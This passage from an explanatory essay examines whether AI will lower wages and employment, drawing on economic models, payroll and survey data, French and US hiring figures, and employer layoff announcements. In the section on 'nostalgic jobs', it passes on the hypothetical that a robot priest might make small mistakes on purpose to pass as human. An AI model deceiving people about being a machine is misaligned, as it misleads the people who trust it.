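Smith's critics mostly accept the principle of comparative advantage but deny that it implies much about pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but keep far fewer than they did before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any given level. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could keep their comparative advantage in "a handful of residual tasks" but earn a fraction of today's wages.

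Restrepo has a more technical objection. People often take comparative advantage, a principle from David Ricardo's theory of trade, to mean that each country should specialise completely. In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. AI with abundant computing would be like the large country, so it need not leave any kind of work entirely to people.

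*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down when AI is strong enough. The assumption that the supply of each trading partner is fixed looks especially weak, because companies can build more data centres, whereas a country cannot quickly double its population. Computing goes to the most valuable uses first, so each new data centre serves a slightly less valuable one. Eventually the insurer is bidding against uses as low in value as generating cat videos, and the ceiling falls back to nearly $2.

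So the dispute is about how fast computing will grow compared with the valuable uses for it. Thompson and colleagues offer some support for Smith's side. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer. But software has improved even faster than hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for language models had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, compared with 45-fold for more efficient hardware. Since better algorithms reduce the computing needed to replace an hour of work, they can lower the wage ceiling even if chips stay expensive. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people will have work to do, but it doesn't imply that the work will pay well.

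### Work that might stay human

Perhaps AI will never be able to do everything, and the tasks it can't do will become the most valuable in the economy. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) lends this some support with a model in which productivity is particularly sensitive to tasks that few workers do, which hold up everything else. If AI designed a thousand new drugs a month and only a few hundred people could run clinical trials, those people could command very high pay.

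But a high price is also the best reason to automate a task, as with the power lines. A bottleneck also may not need many people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. In their model, as machines master harder tasks, the shrinking group of workers who can still do what machines can't earns more and more, while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

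Plumbers and nurses have another kind of protection, because AI would need a body to do their work. Restrepo treats this as a matter of cost, including the energy to run machines as well as the computing. A plumber's wage is then capped by the hourly cost of a robot that can do the same work. That cost may stay high for some time. Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but requires a lot of computation for a machine. Even so, they think progress in robotics will probably expose manual jobs to automation much as AI exposes office jobs.

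Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people will make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Ten years of halving cuts a cost about a thousandfold, so the estimate can only apply to tasks that are now extremely expensive to automate. Still, machines can often do a job long before they can do it more cheaply than a person.

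Some customers will want a human whatever machines can do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, names the "relational sector", where people pay partly for the human relationship, as one candidate for what will stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, in which human struggle is the whole point. They also note that as people get richer they spend more on health care, entertainment and education, and many jobs in those fields involve personal contact.

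Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human when an AI does the job better. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still want to see a person instead. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but unconvincing for football, where spectators want to watch people play.

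Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. But human judges might be hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and a robot priest might make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human.

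If most income goes to the owners of computing power, demand for human priests, waiters and footballers will also depend on how many people own some of that computing power or receive a share of the proceeds from a government.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Restrepo's main results concern the economy's long-run state, while Korinek and Suh pay more attention to the transition. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. They then simulate four scenarios that differ in how many hard tasks there are.

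| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
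| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be that far away. His forecast about radiologists was wrong, so these timelines call for some caution. The simulations show what would follow from each assumption, but not which assumption is right.

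Wages can rise for most of the way to full automation and then fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital (machines, buildings and computing) for every unit of labour, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As machines take over the first four-fifths of tasks, wages climb to nearly seven times their starting level, because capital is plentiful for the automated tasks while workers are scarce for the rest. Soon afterwards, too few unautomated tasks remain to employ everyone. Workers then compete with machines for automated tasks, and wages fall by about 85%.

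That brings wages back to where they were before any automation. Restrepo's proof holds in this example because workers end up no poorer than in an economy without machines, even though they lose 85% of their pay. The example also shows why past wage growth is weak evidence about AGI. The model would predict two centuries of rising wages whether wages were going to keep rising or were about to fall.

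Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automating a task frees workers for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down, while investment in machines raises the value of the work that still needs people. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, and an endless supply of hard tasks, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks still need people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises their scenarios for a wider audience, warns that wages may decline if automation goes too quickly, "even if full automation is never reached".

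A limited supply of natural resources makes the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed supply limits how much new capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces capital growth, however many tasks remain for people.

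Automated research would help raise wages. If AI speeds up science, each unit of capital and each worker who competes with it will produce more. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, wage growth accelerates even as labour's share of income declines. They expect scarce resources to eventually slow this growth too, but they do not model the two effects together.

A government could also hold automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wanted the highest possible wage growth would change nothing for 14 years and then slow automation. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost everything it could have produced. Letting the machines work and sharing out the income would probably make more sense, if the machines' owners could be made to agree.

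### Why speed matters

Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce on the path to AGI, firms automate gradually, and workers have time to move from one task to another. If computing is plentiful but a better algorithm is still needed, a task can become automatable suddenly. Wages then change abruptly, and workers whose last task has just become automatable always take a pay cut.

Even this is too kind, because in both models everyone who loses a task finds other work at once. Real people spend months looking. A standard formula for steady unemployment takes this into account:

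u = s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. Unemployment settles at the level where as many people find jobs as lose them. All the rates that follow are illustrative.

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 25% of job seekers find one (f), unemployment is 3.8%. In a labour force of 1,000, about 38 people are looking for work, and each month about ten people lose a job and ten find one. If AI doubles the rate of job loss to 2%, unemployment rises to 7.4%. The extra job seekers also compete with one another, and employers who expect to automate soon may be slow to hire. If f drops to 15% as a result, unemployment reaches 11.8%, and the average search lengthens from four months to nearly seven.

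The same number of lost jobs therefore raises unemployment more when the losses come quickly. Suppose AI eliminates a tenth of all jobs, on top of the usual 1% monthly losses, while f stays at 25%. Unemployment rises from 3.8% to only 4.0% if these extra losses are spread over twenty years, but to 5.4% if they occur over two. If f also falls to 15% in the two-year case, unemployment reaches 8.6%.

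Employers can produce much of this effect without dismissing anyone. If employers everywhere stopped replacing staff who left, as the insurance firm did, s could stay at 1% while f fell to 15%, and unemployment would rise to 6.25%.

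## What employment data show so far

If employers respond to AI by leaving jobs unfilled, people looking for their first job should be affected first. Economists have therefore focused mainly on young workers, and their results seem to conflict. In the United States, young people's employment has lagged in the occupations where AI can do the most, but unemployment among recent graduates has not clearly risen.

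### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Erik Brynjolfsson is also one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now". The paper uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. ADP serves one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

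"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or help with. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, and nursing aides are not. Between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

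A raw comparison like this can mislead. If a software company runs short of money and stops hiring while a hospital keeps growing, employment of young programmers will fall relative to that of young nursing aides, even if AI has no effect on either employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared workers at the same firm in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze would affect both groups. In this comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to those in the least exposed. The estimates for other ages were much smaller and not statistically significant.

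They also used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, and grew where people mostly used it as an aid. Pay trends were similar across age groups and levels of exposure to AI.

In August 2026 the three economists published a revision with data up to June. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), still reports no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

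On the newer measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later. The earlier 16% figure comes from a different measure, so it isn't comparable with the 19%.

A 19% gap can appear even if fewer than 19% of the jobs disappeared, because workers who move from exposed occupations to others shrink one group and enlarge the other. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second, employment becomes 90 and 110. Employment in the exposed group is then 18% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, although the exposed group lost only 10% of its jobs and nobody is out of work.

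### Unemployment among recent graduates

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to look at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that this group might have its highest unemployment in years, "even without a recession".

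Fairlie and Wu focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work. They compared new graduates' unemployment rate in summer 2026 with the rate in earlier summers and found no spike. The rate is usually almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so a comparison with the preceding spring would show a jump even in a normal year.

They then compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. If AI made it harder for new graduates in particular to find work, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups. It did not rise significantly relative to either.

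The official unemployment rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also added the "sidelined unemployed", who say they want a job but are not searching for one. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still did not rise significantly in summer 2026.

This result and the Stanford one can both be true, because employment in an occupation and unemployment in a cohort are different measures. In a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 graduates, 300 would normally enter exposed occupations, but 57 of them (19%) cannot get in. If all 57 find other work, such as teaching or managing a restaurant, the cohort's employment in exposed occupations falls by 19% but its unemployment does not change. Those 57 may still be worse off, since they presumably preferred the jobs they could not get.

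If a quarter of the 57 stay unemployed instead, the cohort's unemployment rate rises by about 1.4 points. A sample survey of graduates could easily fail to distinguish that rise from chance. Others among the 57 might go back to university, and Fairlie and Wu do not count students.

The two studies also cover different people. The payroll records include many customer service representatives who have no degree and so are not among Fairlie and Wu's graduates. In occupations that employ few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed workers up to the age of 40 had fallen behind.

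### Evidence from Europe

French data show a similar pattern in more detail. In October 2026 the Banque de France, the country's central bank, published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that covers permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the economists had a language model rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account expertise, physical presence and human contact. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed.

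Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique puts the drop in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap between more and less exposed occupations shrinks with workers' age.

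However, fewer young people were also leaving. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an exposed occupation used to hire 200 young people a year and lose 200. After changes of that size, it would hire 144 and lose 154, so it would shrink by only ten people a year but have 56 fewer openings for young people.

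Perhaps 46 of those 56 hires are missing only because 46 fewer people left and needed replacing. But people may be staying because other employers have stopped hiring. The French figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but they help explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Germany's ifo Institute, an economic research organisation, has built an early indicator of AI's effects on work. The institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment of people starting their careers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment remains stable. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, sees "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI".

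Researchers in other countries have found much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions, and a Danish one that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. In Sweden, researchers attributed most of the fall in job advertisements to a weaker economy, but also found young people losing ground to older ones in exposed work, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026).

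### The labour market as a whole

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes how the Budget Lab at Yale University looks for larger changes by tracking how workers are distributed across occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. In 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found mostly stability.

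The latest edition of the lab's tracker, from June 2026, has similar results. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing much as it did when computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though somewhat faster in the first months.

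The Yale result is compatible with the payroll study because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they would normally make up 2% of all workers and their employment is 19% below normal, the shortfall is less than 0.4% of total employment, which would barely show up in a tracker designed to detect a national upheaval.

Few US businesses say AI has changed how many people they employ. The US Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, of those that answered between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. However, a manager who never advertised a job because of AI might not count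 that as a reduction.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Anthropic, published an assessment based on 18 months of the company's research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes him as writing, "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, unemployment had not risen relative to workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors.

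McCrory works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits if customers and legislators believe that AI is not causing job losses. That is a reason for caution, but McCrory was also contradicting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%.

More seriously, this measure is poorly suited to detecting the effect Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted in any exposed occupation. McCrory also pointed out that employment of prime-age workers was close to its highest level in decades, but "prime age" usually means 25 to 54, which excludes most of the payroll study's youngest group.

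#### The November 2026 figures

The US unemployment rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in November 2026 to 4.0%, the latest figure. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell only because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people, which economists call the wrong reason. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force has shrunk by a million people over the past year.

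The US labour force participation rate fell to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Some school leavers may have given up looking for work, but lower immigration also shrinks the labour force. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, noted that net immigration was close to zero. With so few immigrants, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising, by most estimates.

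The headline rate is a poor guide to how easily people can find work. In a research note that Rainey quotes, Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want to work already have jobs. But hourly wages had grown by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and one would expect faster wage growth if employers were desperate for staff.

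### Rival explanations

Young people in jobs exposed to AI could be struggling for other reasons. Economists cannot choose at random which employers use AI, so they need comparisons that rule out as many other causes as possible.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and less exposed workers at the same firm in the same month | Anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as dearer loans | Reasons to cut particular junior jobs |
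| Exposed young workers now and before the pandemic | A simple reversal of pandemic hiring | Any other change since 2022 |
| Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not | A downturn that affects all firms alike | Other differences between the firms |
| New graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | Trouble that all graduates or all young people share | Trouble particular to new graduates |

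Interest rates are the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation for weaker hiring. They rose steeply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had relied on cheap borrowing stopped hiring. Borrowing costs still matter four years later. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

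Brynjolfsson and colleagues have several answers. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for jobs' exposure to rate increases, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. Their best answer was the same-firm comparison, but it is now less secure. In the August revision, those estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on how the economists set up the calculation.

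Firms also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially for work done online, and may since have corrected for it. If that explained the whole decline, exposed young workers should have returned to their earlier position and stayed there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these workers were already back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that their position then kept falling. The French headline figures are weaker evidence against this explanation because they start from November 2022. If French firms were hiring unusually fast that month, part of the 28% drop was a return to normal.

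Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manager may be reluctant to hire a beginner who will rarely be in the office to learn from colleagues, and a job that can be done from home can also move to a country with lower wages. Fairlie and Wu tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to whether its work could be done remotely, and found some evidence of a link with remote work.

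Jobs that people can do from home are often ones that AI can do. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes this overlap in France. The Stanford gap persists when the economists exclude jobs suited to remote work or control for remote work, which suggests that remote work is not the only cause, though it could still account for part of the gap.

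Education might explain another part. The gap between more and less exposed young workers shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account, and some of the gap appeared before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, so the 19% may not hold for the whole country.

Other studies also find a puzzlingly early start. AI World summarises work by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. ChatGPT was then a few months old and could not do much of a junior employee's job. Managers may have acted on what they expected AI to do, or the early adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

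Some of the better evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from computer programming. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, finds that employment in the sector has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value of its output has risen. If customers had wanted less software, output should have fallen too. Either outsourcing or programmers getting more done with AI could produce this pattern.

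AI is probably responsible for some of the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs, but nobody has shown how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

### Why hiring falls before dismissals rise

The Stanford, French and British studies all find the change mainly in hiring. An Irish government report, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*, likewise finds that adjustment has come mostly through "changes in hiring and entry". Fairlie and Wu cite earlier research in which firms facing a new technology cut hiring before laying anyone off.

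Part of the explanation is that a small cut in staff can produce a large cut in hiring. Suppose the insurance firm's managers decide that, with AI, they need 36 claims handlers instead of 40. Eight handlers leave in an ordinary year, so the managers hire four replacements instead of eight. Staff numbers fall by 10% and hiring falls by 50%, without any layoffs.

Hiring figures therefore magnify small changes in the number of workers that firms want. Hiring can also recover quickly. If 36 handlers turn out to be enough, the firm will have to replace the seven or so who leave the next year. A hiring slump that lasts for years suggests either that employers keep reducing the number of workers they want or that fewer workers are leaving, as in France.

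Managers who are unsure what AI can do will also tend to cut hiring first, because that is easier to reverse than dismissing staff. If AI does less than they hoped, they can advertise the empty posts the next year, but they cannot easily rehire a handler with fifteen years' experience. Dismissals would also upset the staff who remained.

AI may also be better at what beginners know. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned from practice and mentors. For example, a new claims handler knows the company handbook, which AI can also use, while an experienced one may also know which local builders inflate their invoices. They found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and had risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more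 on tacit knowledge.

Natural turnover limits how fast firms can shrink without dismissals. The insurer loses a fifth of its handlers each year, so it can cut staff by up to 20% a year just by not hiring. To go from 40 handlers to 20 within a year, it would have to dismiss twelve in addition to the eight who left. Widespread dismissals would therefore suggest that employers had begun to want much faster cuts, unless they were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

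### What the data imply for more capable AI

These studies describe the effects of the AI that employers were using at the time. The French data end in March 2026 and the payroll data in June. If the length of the tasks that leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it more than quadrupled between March and November. Businesses have also been slow to adopt existing AI. According to Tabarrok, only about 18% of US firms reported using AI in any business function when the Census Bureau broadened its question in late 2025.

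Low unemployment in 2026 is strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by that year, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Suppose one theory holds that AI will never cause mass unemployment, and another that it will do so within ten years. Low unemployment in 2026 might have a probability of, say, 95% under the first theory and 85% under the second. Someone who thought the theories equally likely beforehand should now give the first a probability of about 53%.

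Total employment also depends on whether the productivity effect makes up for displacement. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) considers the net effect still uncertain. More capable systems might strengthen both effects, and current data don't show which would grow faster.

The data are more useful as a guide to signs that AI is acquiring tacit knowledge. If it begins to, the employment gap should spread from people in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties. Departures from exposed occupations, which have fallen in France, should rise, and pay should start to drop. As of mid-2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no comparable gap among experienced workers and little change in base pay.

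The present pattern may not last even if AI stops improving, because experienced workers have to start as beginners somewhere. An insurer that hires no 22-year-olds in 2026 will have few 35-year-olds with thirteen years' experience in 2039. If AI still can't do their work by then, the insurer will have to compete for the few people other firms trained.

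## What happens when people believe human work is no longer needed

An insurer may stop hiring 22-year-olds because AI already does their work, or because its managers expect AI to do it soon. If the managers are wrong, the insurer ends up without people it needs. But if enough other employers make the same mistake, trained people can become so scarce that firms automate work that people would otherwise have kept doing.

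### How an expectation can bring about what it predicts

In a 1948 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known example is a run on a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. The rumour was false at first and became true because people acted on it. A belief that was true from the start doesn't count, so the managers' prediction that AI would replace claims handlers wasn't self-fulfilling if it was going to happen whatever anyone expected.

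In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to work and call it "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and individuals expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in people's ability to do it and more reason to invest in AI. The loss of skills then makes the switch to AI "more likely and necessary". Their discussion is one paragraph long, without data or a model, and leaves open when the cycle would operate.

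Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 training a claims handler, who then brings in $8,000 a year more than the insurer pays them. The insurer recovers the training cost after two and a half years. Its managers will train new handlers if they expect people to still be settling claims in ten years, but not if they expect AI to take over the work within two, even if that turns out to take fifteen.

Insurers that stop training new claims handlers save money at first. Then experienced handlers retire, few people are ready to replace them, and insurers bid against one another for those who remain. The yearly cost of employing an experienced handler might rise, for example, from $70,000 to $100,000. What happens next depends on the cost of having AI do the same work, including the cost of its mistakes.

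| Yearly cost of AI doing one handler's work | If insurers keep training people | If insurers stop training people |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | AI takes over | AI takes over |
| $85,000 | People keep the work | Handlers become scarce and AI takes over |
| $120,000 | People keep the work | Handlers become scarce, and insurers start training again |

The belief is self-fulfilling only in the middle row, where AI is too expensive to compete with a well-staffed profession but cheap enough to replace a depleted one. At $120,000 the belief is self-defeating, because the shortage makes training worthwhile again. The same would probably have happened in radiology if hospitals had acted on Hinton's forecast. If AI gets cheaper every year, it will eventually cost less than $70,000, so the belief only makes automation happen sooner.

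One insurer can't start this cycle alone, since it could hire people whom other firms had trained. Nor can it stop the cycle by continuing to train, because it may lose its new handlers to competitors that spent nothing on training and can offer higher pay. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that human expertise takes years to build, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. When employers eventually notice the shortage, using more AI will be the quickest remedy.

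### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most public sign of what employers believe about AI is what they say when they cut jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In its report of 3 December 2026, the firm counted 75,321 cuts for November. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of these, or 28% (Alexis, 2026, *AI-related job cuts resurge in November*). From January to November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, which is about 21% of all cuts in those months and two-thirds of the 214,218 AI-related cuts the firm has counted since 2023.

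The monthly number of job cuts attributed to AI varies much more than AI's abilities do. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers had attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October, 3% of that month's total.

A few large announcements can produce such swings. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts announced in November by consumer products companies and 15,790 by employers in Ohio. Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, said that month that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, partly because of AI. If that plan accounts for most of both totals, as seems likely, then many of November's "AI job cuts" are due to happen over the next four years and are based on the company's forecast of how many people it will need.

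Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. The previous record was 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, a large insurer, cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% compared with the first eleven months of 2025, but all announced cuts fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from government, which had made exceptionally deep cuts in 2025. Even without government, Blumenfeld's figures imply a fall of more than a fifth. If AI were adding layoffs to the usual number, we would expect the total to rise unless layoffs for other reasons fell at the same time. That may have happened, but some employers may have cited AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

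Employers have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. Cutting staff because sales are weak is bad news for shareholders, but attributing the same cut to AI suggests a modern company with falling costs. Critics call this "AI washing". Companies that sell AI have an extra motive, because attributing their own layoffs to AI advertises the product. Other employers may prefer to hide AI's role and call the cut a restructuring, since customers and remaining staff might resent being told that AI was the reason. So an employer's stated reason is weak evidence of whether AI caused a layoff. *Human Resources Director* notes that announced cuts don't always become actual job losses.

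Better evidence would have to come from measuring the work itself. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, advises firms to define the problem they want AI to solve and then measure the results against the status quo. Her advice is about introducing AI, but it applies just as well to evaluating a layoff.

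Layoff announcements seldom include the evidence needed to show that AI replaced the workers. An insurer that blames AI for the loss of ten claims handlers, for example, should be able to name the tasks the system took over and show that it was doing them before the handlers left. The insurer should also be able to show that the remaining staff settle as many claims as before, without more errors, complaints or overtime, and that it did not send the work to a contractor or a cheaper country. A comparison with a similar branch that did not get the system would make the evidence more convincing.

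### What workers and firms report in surveys

In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans. He reports the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they believed was related to it.

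Three percent of the roughly 160 million employed people in the United States is nearly five million, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts in Challenger's count that employers have attributed to AI. Some of the difference probably reflects real job losses, because small businesses lay people off without announcing it. But workers often can't tell whether they lost a job because of AI, as Dixon acknowledges. The 3% also represents fewer than forty respondents, so a handful of careless answers would change it noticeably.

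Everyone in Dixon's sample had a job, so the survey missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another. James and Pendell cover that group in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. In early 2026, the pollster Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words. Just 1% named AI or automation. Many mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell warn that AI may have influenced some of those decisions without the workers being told.

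Challenger's data suggest a similarly small proportion. Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 announced job cuts a month to AI in 2026, equal to about 0.7% of the 1.9 million people US employers laid off or discharged in March. The comparison is approximate because announced cuts differ from completed layoffs.

Firms have less reason to exaggerate to a government statistician than to their shareholders. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 2.0% said AI had reduced their employment. Tabarrok reports that the answers were similar by firm size, which suggests that small firms, which make up most businesses, were not masking large cuts at big ones. In every sector except information, at least 92% of firms reported no change.

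James and Pendell found that technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. The more frequent users may have got more done, or managers who expected AI to transform the work may have kept the people who seemed readiest for it.

### Students and young mathematicians

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 27% of U.S. workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. A nineteen-year-old with this worry can choose another subject to study, but there is little a fifty-year-old bookkeeper can do about it.

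Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate computing programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate computing programmes lost 27%. Total undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

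The National Student Clearinghouse found that computing enrolment at US colleges fell at every level in autumn 2025. Its *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights Series* shows that by spring 2026, computing enrolment was down 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year ones. Enrolment in the health professions grew by 6% to 7% at the same time. This is consistent with students looking for work that AI can't do, but hospitals have also been dependable employers for reasons unrelated to AI.

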